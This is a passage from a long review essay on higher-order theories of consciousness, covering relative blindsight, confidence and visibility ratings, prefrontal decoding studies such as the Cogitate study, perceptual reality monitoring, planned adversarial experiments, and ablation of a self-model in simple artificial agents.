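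Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the behavioural experiment with 30 students and got the same result. Accuracy did not differ significantly between delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds (p = 0.57), but people reported seeing the target less often at 35 (p < 0.005). They think people used different cues at the two delays. When the mask follows quickly, the visual system fuses it with the target into one image, in which four small black triangles reveal the target's shape. At the longer delay, people see the white shape itself. Someone who infers a diamond from four triangles may reasonably say they didn't see one.

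Jannati and Di Lollo then used a target made of dots, and people had to say whether the missing dot was on the left or the right. The cue was now the same at every delay. They found two pairs of delays with equal accuracy, and within each pair people also reported seeing the target about equally often. This is only moderately strong evidence that there was no difference, because the effect in the first experiment was about 0.56 standard deviations, and the second experiment, with 22 people, had roughly a 70% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

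In a third experiment, 11 people were told to press a button if they "think" they saw the target, instead of if they "actually" saw it, as in the earlier instruction. Reports of seeing it became much more common, but accuracy did not change.

The match in accuracy may also have been imperfect. Suppose people identify 70% of squares and 70% of diamonds after one delay, but after another they favour the answer "square" and identify 95% of squares and only 45% of diamonds. They are right 70% of the time in both cases, but d′ is 1.05 in the first and 1.52 in the second. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment with a measure of performance unaffected by a preference for one answer, and relative blindsight disappeared. It also disappeared when they varied people's criterion for reporting awareness.

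Rounis and colleagues used the same shapes in their magnetic stimulation experiment, but only with the 100-millisecond delay, so a change of cue can't explain their result. The brain scans are harder to defend. Jannati and Di Lollo point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also takes part in perceptual decisions, and may have been more active simply because the white shape was a stronger signal than the triangles.

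### Betting against a blank

Lau later helped cast doubt on the stronger claim that healthy people can identify a stimulus with no awareness of it. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) begins with a survey in which 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% thought nobody had demonstrated it convincingly.

The usual evidence is that people answer correctly about things they say they did not see, but "not seen" may only mean "less clear than most of the others". Peters and Lau avoided this problem by having people compare their confidence in two answers. Each trial had two intervals, one with a tilted patch between masks and a blank one with masks alone. Nine observers judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on the answer they felt surer of. A person with complete blindsight would judge the patch's tilt correctly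 more than half the time but bet on the blank interval as often as on the one with the patch.

As soon as the observers could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet better than chance. When they got 75% of the tilts right, they bet on the real patch 69% of the time. An ideal observer would show a similar gap, because noise in both intervals affects the bet but noise in only one affects the tilt judgement. The gap therefore need not mean a partial loss of awareness. In a control experiment, observers chose the interval that looked more visible, and the results were similar.

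Peters and Lau conclude that anyone who can discriminate a stimulus above chance probably experiences it. Their data don't rule out a small gap between discrimination and experience, because the ideal observer model explained 56.5% of the variation in people's behaviour and a version with slightly noisier bets explained almost as much, 56.3%. *Relative* blindsight could also exist, since it requires only that people are less aware of a stimulus in one condition than in another.

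Later results are mixed. In *Feature-Based Attentional Weighting and Re-weighting in the Absence of Visual Awareness*, people scored 0.52 when judging the orientation of gratings they reported as unseen, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.71 for gratings they partly saw. The review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* lists several other experiments in which reports and performance agree. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, which describes a comparison like Peters and Lau's using slightly misaligned lines, reports inconclusive evidence of unconscious perception for unmasked lines that lasted 1.15 milliseconds or less.

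*Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* reports a different kind of separation in the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid sequence. As the gap between the targets changed, recall of the second target and ratings of its visibility changed in different ways. This may be relative blindsight, or people may have changed what they were willing to call visible.

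### One channel, two channels or a hierarchy

*The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2016) examines what kind of system would make reports of seeing and accuracy diverge. Maniscalco and Lau reproduced relative blindsight with masked shapes. They found that, at delays with equal accuracy, visibility ratings also differed in how well they predicted which answers were correct. They then fitted three families of model to the data.

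In a single-channel model, the answer and the rating depend on the same signal. Suppose that after a short delay the signal averages 1 for a diamond and −1 for a square, with a standard deviation of 1, and that after a long delay the averages and standard deviation are 1.5 times as large. People answer by the signal's sign and say "seen" when it is above 1.5 or below −1.5. They are right 84% of the time at both delays, but say "seen" on 31% of trials after the short delay and 52% after the long one. The model therefore explains the original effect but not the second difference, because multiplying every signal by 1.5 doesn't improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

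In a dual-channel model, two independent streams of processing contribute differently to answers and ratings. In the simplest case, people use both streams to answer but only one to judge visibility. Suppose the stream behind the ratings has a d′ of 0.6 after the short delay and 0.8 after the long one, and the other stream has the reverse. Someone who combines the two as well as possible has a d′ of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 after both delays, but their ratings draw on a better signal after the long delay.

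In a hierarchical model, a late stage produces the confidence rating by evaluating the early processing behind the answer. If the early stage has a d′ of 1 and noise of 1 at both delays, and the late stage adds noise of 1 after the short delay and 0.5 after the long one, the d′ available for the ratings is 0.71 after the short delay and 0.89 after the long one. The answers are equally accurate at both delays because they don't pass through the late stage.

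The hierarchical models performed best after Maniscalco and Lau adjusted for model complexity. This supports the idea that visibility judgements involve a representation distinct from the first-order state. However, the masks and shapes are the type that Jannati and Di Lollo criticised. If people switch from using the triangles as a cue to using the whole shapes as the delay grows, that switch may explain some of the apparent evaluation.

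The result is almost no evidence about where in the brain either stage happens. The models describe key presses, and "late" means only that one computation uses the output of another. Both stages could be in the visual cortex, or the late stage could be spread across a dozen regions. The hyper-model in beautiful loop theory also evaluates the quality of other processing, so a hierarchical model would be consistent with that theory too. The theories differ over whether losing the late stage would make the answers worse, and fitting models to healthy people can't show whether it would.

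### Confident but not seeing

Even a good measure of visibility may not measure confidence. On each trial, Rausch and Zehetleitner showed 20 people a small grating for 200 milliseconds at one of six contrasts, including zero, and asked them whether it was horizontal or vertical. The participants then used a joystick to rate both how clearly they had seen the grating and how confident they were in their answer.

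When people rated their confidence in the bottom quarter of the scale, they also rated visibility in the bottom quarter on 96% of trials. But when they rated visibility in the bottom quarter, they rated confidence there on only 62%. So people were often fairly confident about a grating they had hardly seen, and almost never saw one clearly without being confident.

The confidence and seeing ratings differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. They should have been about equally good at this if both came from one signal and people were simply more willing to claim confidence than to claim seeing. The table shows how well people judged the orientation and how informative each rating was, using measures closely related to d′ and meta-d′.

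| Contrast | Judging the orientation | Visibility ratings | Confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 5.0% | 1.55 | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| 5.5% | 1.83 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 6.9% | 1.94 | 1.31 | 2.56 |

At a contrast of 5%, confidence was as informative as an ideal observer's, while visibility was about a quarter as informative. At the two highest contrasts, confidence reflected more information than the answers did, perhaps because people noticed some of their own mistakes.

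However, when people answered wrongly, their visibility ratings still rose somewhat with the grating's contrast (a correlation of 0.20), whereas their confidence hardly did (0.05), so visibility was not just a poorer version of confidence. The evidence for this difference between the correlations is moderate. The difference would make sense if people can see that a grating is there, and how strong it is, without being able to tell which way it runs.

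The experiment probably favoured confidence somewhat, because the word "error" appeared after each wrong answer and people could have learned from this when to be confident. The pattern also depends on the task and the scale. Rausch and Zehetleitner cite a study of masked objects in which confidence predicted accuracy less well than a four-step awareness scale, although that scale mixes clear seeing with a vague feeling that something appeared.

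If people can lose one judgement without the other, the patients with anterior prefrontal damage may have lost only the ability to tell when they were right about the dots. People with type 2 blindsight seem to have the opposite problem. The two groups would form a double dissociation between confidence and seeing only if the prefrontal patients saw the dots normally, which nobody checked.

### Does metacognition refute the transitivity principle?

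*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* (2020) uses findings about metacognition to argue against all higher-order theories. It starts from a strong form of the transitivity principle, that a state is conscious if and only if the subject is aware of it. It then cites studies of metacognition as showing that people can be aware of a state that remains unconscious. If they can, the principle is false, and so is every theory that depends on it.

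The argument depends on results like those of Lucie Charles and colleagues, which Rausch and Zehetleitner also discuss. People identified masked digits and could tell when they had made a mistake, even on trials where they said the digit was invisible. Knowing that an answer was wrong seems to require awareness of something about the perception that led to it.

Such a case refutes only half of the principle, the claim that awareness of a state is enough to make it conscious. A theorist could drop this claim and still hold that awareness is necessary, but would then have to say what else an experience requires. The case is less of a problem for beautiful loop theory, which treats its three conditions as jointly necessary and so is not contradicted by a single piece of unconscious self-knowledge.

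Most higher-order theorists would rather deny that confidence is the kind of awareness their theories require. Rausch and Zehetleitner interpret a visibility rating as a sign that people represent themselves as seeing something, and a confidence rating as a sign that they represent themselves as having performed well. On this interpretation, their volunteers sometimes knew that they had answered correctly without knowing that they had seen the grating. This is consistent with the transitivity principle, which concerns awareness of seeing.

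A second reply relies on the condition that the awareness must seem immediate. People could infer that they were probably right from how quickly or easily they answered, and this would not make their seeing conscious, just as inferring that you are angry from your clenched jaw does not make the anger conscious. This is a fair objection to many confidence tasks, but not all. In Peters and Lau's first experiment, people placed their bets before they gave their answers, so they couldn't use the speed of their key presses. A feeling of being right can also come immediately, without any sense of inference. A type 2 patient who simply feels sure seems to meet the condition of immediacy, so the theorist has to return to the first reply, that feeling sure is not awareness of seeing.

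I think the first reply is right, though it has a high price.

A theorist cannot count the loss of confidence judgements after prefrontal damage as evidence for higher-order theories while dismissing confidence in an unseen stimulus as irrelevant to experience. If confidence is irrelevant to experience, then the prefrontal patients' ratings of the dots, the monkeys' bets and the rats' waiting times all concern something else.

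### A measure that could still count against the theory

If we set confidence aside, visibility is the best remaining measure, provided that accuracy is equal and the measure doesn't depend on what people are willing to call "seen". Peters and Lau's control experiment comes close, since people only had to choose the more visible of two intervals. The method also doesn't need many trials. If a person's d′ for telling a patch from a blank is 1, they should choose correctly 76% of the time. If stimulation halves it to 0.5, they should choose correctly 64% of the time. With 400 trials in each condition, we could normally detect this difference in a single person.

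But comparing two intervals can fail to detect a general fading of experience. If losing the monitor made everything look equally dim, the patch would still look clearer than the blank, and the person would score normally.

Studying patients with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex could avoid this problem, because such damage can affect vision mainly in the opposite half of the visual field. An experimenter could show one patch on each side, check that the patient judges the tilt equally well on both, and ask which patch looks clearer. A patient with no preference should choose each side about half the time, and over 200 trials would rarely choose either side less than 43% or more than 57% of the time.

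| Judging the tilt at equal contrast | Which patch looks clearer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on both sides | The one on the unaffected side | The damaged area contributes to experience but not to the answers, as a separate monitor would |
| Equal on both sides | Neither | The area is not needed for experience, even if confidence is worse on the affected side |
| Worse on the affected side | The one on the unaffected side | The area helps with seeing itself, as a first-order theory or a distributed self-model could allow |

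The second result would count against a higher-order theory that places the monitor in the damaged area, if the damage were complete and each side of the brain mainly monitored the opposite half of the visual field. If either side could monitor the whole field, the same result would count against the theory only after damage to both sides, which would leave no unaffected half of the visual field for comparison.

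A visibility report alone could not refute the core of the theory, because a sincere report of seeing seems to require a representation of oneself as seeing. Researchers would need to identify that representation by some means other than the report, and then find someone who has it but sees nothing, or someone who sees but lacks it.

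## Searching for higher-order representations with brain recordings

Researchers can use brain recordings to look for higher-order representations without relying entirely on what people report. They usually do this by decoding, which means training a program, the decoder, on recordings with known labels, such as "face" or "object", and then testing whether it can label new recordings. When two labels are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time. If the decoder does better than that using activity from one region, that region carries information about the difference between faces and objects.

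The theories disagree about what a decoder should find, and where.

| Information | Rich monitor | Sparse monitor | Distributed self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, shapes and other details of what the person sees | In the monitor as well as in sensory areas | Needed only in sensory areas | Needed only in sensory areas |
| Whether a perception is reliable or real | In the monitor | In the monitor | In many regions |

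Distributed accounts also require that no single region be indispensable. Recordings cannot show this, because even if the information is found in many regions, a single monitor might have sent it to all of them.

Decoding information from a region such as the prefrontal cortex (PFC) shows that the information is present there, but not that the brain uses it there. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), the philosopher Block notes that researchers can use activity in an anaesthetised animal's visual areas to decode what is in front of it.

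People's mistakes can help show which brain region their answers come from. Suppose a person judges whether faint patches tilt left or right and gets 20% wrong. On those errors, a decoder applied to recordings from region A identifies the true tilt 90% of the time, so region A contained information that the person failed to use. A decoder applied to region B identifies the tilt that the person wrongly reported 70% of the time. Region B is the better candidate for the source of the answers, but it might only receive each answer after another region has determined it. Researchers would have to disturb region B to see whether the answers change.

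### Does confidence have one code?

If the brain uses a single monitoring process for every task, a decoder trained to recognise confidence in one task should also recognise it in another. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They scanned 30 people and analysed data from 24. Participants chose the brighter of two items in one task and the item they had just studied in the other. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, so the materials could not explain a difference between them. After each answer, participants either rated their confidence from 1 to 4 or pressed a number the computer had highlighted.

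Morales and colleagues found that shared patterns of activity predicted confidence in both tasks, in a widespread network along the midline of the brain, at the front and the back. In the anterior prefrontal cortex, the patterns that predicted confidence were specific to each task. The shared signals also predicted whether answers were correct on trials without a confidence rating, so they are not merely a by-product of giving one.

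A lack of data is unlikely to fully explain why the decoders failed to transfer between tasks. Each of them learned from only six averaged patterns, but the decoders that worked within a single task learned from four.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single module that uses one code, unless the module is the shared network and the anterior prefrontal cortex does something else. They fit a distributed self-model whose parts specialise to some degree, but they would also fit a small monitor that computes confidence and sends it to many other regions. The scanner took one image every 2.34 seconds, which is far too slow to show where the signal appeared first.

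The surgical patients lost anterior prefrontal tissue, but their confidence about words was still informative. If that area carries a code for confidence in memories as well as perceptions, either enough of the memory code survived or the patients did not need it.

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, pooled 47 imaging studies with 2,215 participants. In the 36 studies that looked for activity rising or falling with confidence, they found nine clusters. Most were in the frontal lobes and the insula; the rest were in the precuneus, the left lateral parietal cortex and the right ventral striatum, a region best known for its part in reward. Judgements about decisions preferentially engaged the right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, while judgements about memory engaged the parahippocampal cortex on both sides.

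A map like this shows where activity changes with confidence, but two tasks can activate the same spot in different patterns. The activity could also reflect something that accompanies confidence, such as satisfaction at being right. Only 11 of the studies related brain activity to how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, and their combined results were inconclusive. *The neurological implications of metacognition* cites this meta-analysis when it attributes metacognition to distributed networks, so it provides no independent support.

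### What the Cogitate study found in the prefrontal cortex

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, published a much bigger decoding study in *Nature*, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues). It tested two theories, neither of them higher-order. Global workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts what a person is conscious of. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find this network mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

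The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button for a few targets, such as a particular face, so most pictures required no response. Of the participants, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The table gives approximate decoding accuracies.

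| What the decoder had to tell apart | Method | Guessing | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from objects | Electrodes | 50% | Over 95% | 70% |
| Faces from objects | fMRI | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Faces pointing left, right or forward | Electrodes | 33% | 95% | No better than guessing |
| Faces pointing left, right or forward | Magnetic fields | 33% | 75% | 35% |
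| Faces pointing left, right or forward | fMRI | 33% | 45% | No better than guessing |

The 35% may come from signals that leaked in from the back of the brain. The prefrontal electrodes also picked up no information about which face, object or letter a person was seeing. Bayes factors between 5 and 9 favoured the absence of prefrontal information about which way faces were turned. A lack of electrodes can't explain the difference between the regions, since there were 576 in the prefrontal areas and 583 at the back.

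The participants could plainly see which way each face pointed, so a rich monitor in the prefrontal cortex should have represented that direction. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, such as that of Brown, Lau and LeDoux. They exempt theories, such as Fleming's and Cleeremans's, on which the prefrontal cortex only enables a person to be conscious of content held elsewhere. The results therefore count against versions of HOROR that place its representations in the prefrontal cortex, but not against the theory's core claim.

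A failure to find the information a higher-order theory predicts counts against the theory only to the extent that the electrodes could have detected it. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Suppose that of 1,000 neurons near an electrode, 500 fire 20 times a second for faces pointing left and 10 times for faces pointing right, and the other 500 do the reverse. The average is 15 in both cases, so the electrode registers no difference. This cancellation is less likely in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences, than in the prefrontal cortex, where they often do not.

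The study also missed information that was presumably present at the back of the cortex. Decoders failed to identify the orientation of objects from activity in either region, and one analysis of the electrodes at the back failed to distinguish individual faces. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel says that theories like HOROR require conscious content to be decodable from the prefrontal cortex in principle. Failing to decode it with these methods is therefore evidence against those theories but does not refute them.

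The timing of the prefrontal responses is also a difficulty for sparse theories. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 99 responded when a picture appeared, whatever its category, as a tag meaning "something is there" might. But category could be decoded only briefly (roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds). Such a tag should also change when the picture vanishes and the screen goes blank, yet no electrode showed the predicted response at both the picture's appearance and its disappearance, although a looser search found one.

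Fleming could reply that his theory requires prefrontal activity when a person actively decides that nothing is there, and that nobody had to make that decision here. Lau could reply that the tag fades without a burst of activity. Both replies are plausible, but recordings can't test a sparse theory until its proponents specify how long the tag lasts.

The study provides much less evidence about distributed self-modelling. The decoders tested for faces and letters, which are things in the world, and nobody measured what the participants' brains represented about themselves. All the pictures were also easy to see, so the study could not compare the same picture seen and unseen.

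### Pointers

Block thinks both sides have overemphasised prefrontal decoding, which he says shows "too much" because prefrontal theories of consciousness do not need it. The prefrontal cortex could contain pointers to perceptual representations instead of copies of them. In a computer, a pointer is the stored address of some data. A prefrontal pointer would similarly direct the rest of the brain to a representation in the visual cortex, and could add a judgement about its reliability. Lau's recent version of higher-order theory works this way. Michel compares the prefrontal cortex in such theories to a complicated light switch, which shows whether the light is on but nothing about the objects in the room.

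An address can still reveal some content. If one visual area specialises in faces and another in objects, pointers to them will differ, and a decoder could use that difference to tell faces from objects. Pointers to a left-facing and a right-facing face could be identical because both lead to the face area. This would produce the pattern in the Cogitate data, where category can be decoded but direction cannot. However, this explanation came after the fact, and Block offers a simpler one, that people are more interested in faces than in which way they are turned.

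According to Michel, pointer theories instead predict that the prefrontal cortex will interact with sensory areas during conscious perception. The Cogitate evidence on this is mixed. In the electrode recordings, the measure of synchrony that the researchers had chosen in advance showed no link of the predicted kind between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects. Another measure, which they tried afterwards, showed brief links with both areas.

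Block also describes a problem for the idea that pointers make perceptions conscious. When surgeons stimulate a patient's prefrontal cortex with electrodes, the patient's ongoing experience, such as seeing the doctor's face, hardly ever changes. If a pointer made the patient conscious of the face, one might expect stimulation to degrade or redirect the pointer. Block urges caution about this null result, since stimulation could also affect a patient's ability to report a change.

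### The bored monkey problem

Prefrontal decoding also shows "too little", in Block's view, because the decoded activity may reflect thoughts about a stimulus rather than the experience of it. He calls this the bored monkey problem. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and experience switches between the two every few seconds. Researchers have decoded which of two moving patterns a monkey is seeing from its prefrontal cortex, using its eye movements in place of a report. But a monkey with nothing else to do may well notice which way the pattern is moving, and the decoder may be picking up that thought.

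Higher-order theorists who identify the higher-order representation with a thought can reply that a thought is what their theory predicts. But the theory requires a thought about the monkey's own seeing, such as "I am seeing the pattern move up", rather than one about the world, such as "The pattern is moving up". The two thoughts would occur together so often that a decoder trained on the direction of movement could not separate them.

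Block's best evidence comes from an experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues, who played vowels hidden in noise. In some sessions people identified the vowels, and in others they did something unrelated, such as watching for a green circle. When a vowel was near the threshold of hearing, widespread brain activity either followed it or did not, with few cases in between. During the unrelated tasks, the experimenters sometimes asked what was on the person's mind. People were more likely to answer "the sound" after widespread activity.

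People said that the sound was on their minds only 19% of the time overall, and 33% of the time for the clearest vowels. Yet they identified vowels correctly about 95% of the time in a range of clarity where they mostly did not say this. Block infers that they may often have heard the vowel in the background without thinking about it. If so, the widespread activity reflects thinking about the vowel.

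I find this suggestive but not conclusive. The 95% comes from sessions in which people were listening for vowels, and someone attending to a green circle may not hear them as well. Even for the faintest vowels, which people could identify only by guessing, 16% said that the sound was on their minds, though some of them probably meant the noise.

### Recordings from inside the human brain

Electrodes inside the skull can locate activity more precisely than scanners, and fine wires can record from single neurons. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 articles on such recordings in people. Only seven of the studies compared single-neuron activity when people did and did not perceive a stimulus, and four of those focused on the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. None recorded single neurons in the lateral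 prefrontal cortex, where many higher-order theorists would look first. So the cancellation described above could still be hiding a rich representation there.

One of the seven supports Fleming's suggestion that the parietal cortex helps to estimate whether something is there. Michael Pereira and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of one person who received faint vibrations. Some neurons responded more when the person noticed the vibration, and their activity also reflected confidence. This activity still varied with the vibration's strength when the person did not have to report anything, so planning a report can't explain all of it. However, the same neurons seem to accumulate evidence about the vibration, so they look less like a separate monitor.

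In a study of binocular rivalry, neurons in the medial temporal lobe began to fire for an image more than a second before the person reported seeing it. Activity in two frontal areas, the anterior cingulate and the pre-supplementary motor area, predicted the switch even earlier. The frontal areas may help determine which image the person sees, in which case they would contribute to causing the experience without being part of it. The early firing shows that a region can contain information about an image before the person is conscious of it.

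The group that wrote the review also ran the most direct test of whether prefrontal signals depend on reporting. They showed faint faces to 29 patients, who pressed a button for each face they saw, and trained decoders to tell seen faces from unseen ones. The decoders also worked in every region the researchers examined when the patients had to wait before responding. In a third experiment, the patients reported nothing, and the researchers used fainter and stronger faces, assuming that people would see the stronger ones more often. Only decoders using recordings from the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, could tell the two apart.

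This fits Block's suspicion that much of the frontal signal comes after perception. But Stockart and colleagues warn that the decoder's failure in frontal regions doesn't show that these regions are irrelevant. People with nothing to report may pay less attention and so see fewer of the faces, and the electrodes may have been too coarse. The test was also harder for a sparse monitor to pass than it looks, because the decoder was trained on reports of seeing and then had to recognise differences in brightness.

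### How the brain tells seeing from imagining

Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory predicts a tag that separates perception from imagination. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain that such a mechanism would be useful because creatures that use imagination to plan and remember risk mistaking a simulation for reality.

People in an experiment quickly learn to expect real images, which affects what they report. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) avoided this in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* by giving each participant only one critical trial. They found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, and that people judge whether something is real by the strength of the combined signal.

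Suppose a faint pattern on a screen produces a signal of 1, imagining the same pattern produces 0.8, and the person judges anything above 1.5 to be real. Neither seems real alone, but together they reach 1.8 and seem real. Someone whose imagination produced a signal of 1.6 would judge the imagined pattern to be real even with nothing on the screen.

If the brain assigns the tag based on signal strength alone, the tag could be even sparser than Lau's theory suggests, because the brain could compare the signal's strength with a threshold without representing its source. This would bring Lau's theory close to Fleming's.

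It also complicates the search for the tag. Because signal strength predicts the judgement, a decoder reading the visual cortex could often predict whether a person will call something real, even if the judgement happens elsewhere. To find a separate tag, researchers would need a region whose response differs greatly between signals of 1.4 and 1.6, which fall on either side of the threshold, but not between signals of 1.6 and 1.8. In the visual cortex, the response should change by about the same amount in both cases.

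Confidence ratings cannot be used in place of a measure of the tag. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked people whether they had detected a pattern and how confident they were. The confidence ratings did not separate imagination from reality, so the brain regions where activity changes with confidence are not necessarily the ones that do.

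### Two projects designed to test higher-order theories

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funds two collaborations that are testing higher-order theories directly. The neuroscientist Biyu He directs the first-order against higher-order project, which compares HOROR and perceptual reality monitoring with recurrent processing theory. Fleming and Cleeremans lead ETHOS, which compares higher-order theories with one another, but they do not run its experiments. The foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) describes three planned experiments, and Biyu He's project has two.

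| Experiment | Prediction at risk |
|---|---|
| ETHOS: adaptation | Rich theories: the higher-order state repeats the content of the experience. Sparse theories: it tracks only qualities such as strength or reliability |
| ETHOS: scans during perception and imagination | Perceptual reality monitoring: the higher-order code separates the two |
| ETHOS: hypnosis | Theories that rule out strong misrepresentation: a higher-order state cannot give an experience a colour that the visual state lacks |
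| He's project: peripheral vision | Recurrent processing theory: when performance is equal, activity in the visual cortex matches experience |
| He's project: change blindness | Prefrontal theories: prefrontal activity matches experience once later processing has been controlled for |

In adaptation, the brain's response to something weakens after a person has looked at it for a long time. A monitor with its own copy of a colour or tilt might adapt to it separately from the visual cortex, but a bare tag has no colour or tilt to adapt to.

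The peripheral vision experiment looks for "subjective inflation", in which people experience more colour and detail at the edge of vision than their visual cortex represents. In February 2025 Block, a co-leader of the project, said that inflation was real and described the early behavioural results as "weakly supporting the higher-order theory" but not conclusive. He expected the best evidence to come from the brain scans, which were still under way.

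Inflation alone would not show that a higher-order region supplies the extra colour, because people might just be more willing to call something colourful at the edge of vision, or feedback within the visual cortex might fill the colour in. Inflation could best support rich theories, in which the higher-order state contains colours and so could add them. Block points out that pointers contain no colours. When researchers remove the colour from the edges of a picture and people fail to notice, a pointer theorist therefore has to say that they overlooked the change, and cannot say that a prefrontal representation supplied the missing colour.

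In change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in a picture. He's second experiment asks whether prefrontal activity still matches what people consciously see after controlling for later processes, such as thinking about what they saw. A mismatch would count against higher-order theories, and a match would count against first-order theories. But it is hard to know what someone experiences when they miss a change. Higher-order theorists tend to think that people never consciously saw the feature that changed. Block thinks they may have seen it without forming a concept of it, and so could not compare it with what came next. The two sides would have to agree on some sign of experience other than noticing the change before either could accept the result.

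### Testing misrepresentation

*Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* argues that we should expect misrepresentation because brains are fallible. Information can degrade as it passes between brain areas, or an area can process it wrongly. If experience depends on one state representing another, such faults should sometimes cause a mismatch between the two.

This makes misrepresentation plausible only if the second state exists. A first-order theorist can accept that brains go wrong in all these ways and say that each fault changes what the person sees. Block uses the same expectation to argue against double representation. He says that if the brain holds two representations of everything we consciously see, they should sometimes conflict, and that nobody has given a convincing example. The lack of examples is harder to explain if faults are common. Anton syndrome, in which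 blind people insist they can see, might be an example, but it may involve only a false belief.

Block also argues that having the right thought is not enough to produce the corresponding experience. You can think that you are seeing a surface as pure red and pure green all over at once, but you will not have that experience without special equipment that holds the image still on the retina. Rosenthal could answer that such a deliberate thought is not the automatic, seemingly immediate kind that his theory requires. Block replies that no kind of thought would produce the experience.

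The ETHOS hypnosis experiment, led by the psychologist Zoltan Dienes, tries to produce a conflict on purpose. Fleming gives the example of hypnotising someone into seeing a red apple as green. The result depends on what the person's brain represents under hypnosis.

| Visual cortex | Higher-order region | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Misrepresentation, as Rosenthal and Brown allow |
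| Green | Green | The suggestion changed the first-order state, which any of the theories can accept |
| Red | No colour found | The person may only be saying "green", or the decoder may have missed the colour |

Even the first of these results would face a version of the bored monkey problem. A hypnotised person who has heard that the apple is green may think about green, or prepare to say "green", without seeing it. A decoder would find green in the prefrontal cortex in each case. A better test would measure something that only the experience of green should change, such as how quickly the person finds the apple among green leaves, without asking about the colour. If they became slower while their visual cortex still represented red, the green in the prefrontal cortex would be much harder to attribute to a thought about what to say.

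## Removing and locating self-monitoring in artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and delete any part without damaging the parts around it. The network does not recover afterwards, and researchers can run it through the same trials with and without the part. This avoids several problems with brain lesions, but researchers still have to work out what the missing part did.

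### An agent built with a monitor

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua tests simple agents that move through a small grid world. The agent sees a noisy cue of one of two types and reports which type it saw by going to one of two places. On half of the trials, a flag then prompts the agent to report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong. A lower value counts as declining to bet and scores nothing.

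Each agent has a workspace, which is a shared memory with four slots. The part of the agent that chooses actions reads the workspace directly. A separate self-model reads a summary of the workspace, the agent's other working memory, the actions it is considering and two measures of uncertainty, but never the visual input itself. The confidence output reads only the self-model.

The agents learned the task over 4,000 episodes by imitating a program that already knew the right actions. An extra signal trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's intended answer was correct. The agents therefore learned from labelled successes and errors rather than from winning and losing bets, and Phua leaves open whether rewards alone would have been enough.

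After training 20 agents from different random starting points, Phua set the self-model's output to zero and changed nothing else. Accuracy was 88.5% before and 88.2% after, while type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values also lowered AUROC to about 0.50, so an active pathway with the wrong contents did not preserve it. When Phua removed the workspace and left the self-model intact, AUROC was 0.492.

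An agent can lose all its metacognition and still do quite well at betting. Without the self-model, confidence stayed at about 0.54 whatever happened, so the agents would have bet on almost every trial. Since 88% of their answers were right, they would have averaged 0.76 points per trial, against 0.88 for an agent that declined every losing bet.

### What the wiring already implied

This is the general loss expected if self-monitoring depends on a single module, and Phua compares it to blindsight. But the network's design guaranteed this result. The confidence output had one source of information, which Phua replaced with a constant. Every correct trial therefore received the same confidence as every error, so the AUROC had to be 0.5. Accuracy could not fall, because the part that chooses actions received no input from the self-model.

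The experiment therefore shows that an agent with a separate monitor can learn its task. It doesn't test whether monitoring needs a separate part, because none of the agents compared had distributed monitoring. Phua did compare the self-model with a standard statistical summary that keeps whatever varies most. The self-model predicted correctness only about five percentage points better, so much of the information about correctness seems to have been available elsewhere in the agent, although the confidence output could get it only through the self-model.

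Zeroing the self-model produces only a single dissociation, although the paper calls the result a double one. Removing the workspace doesn't produce the opposite dissociation, because confidence became uninformative too. It also reveals little about the self-model, because an agent that has to guess can't tell which guesses are right unless another part of it still has information about the cue.

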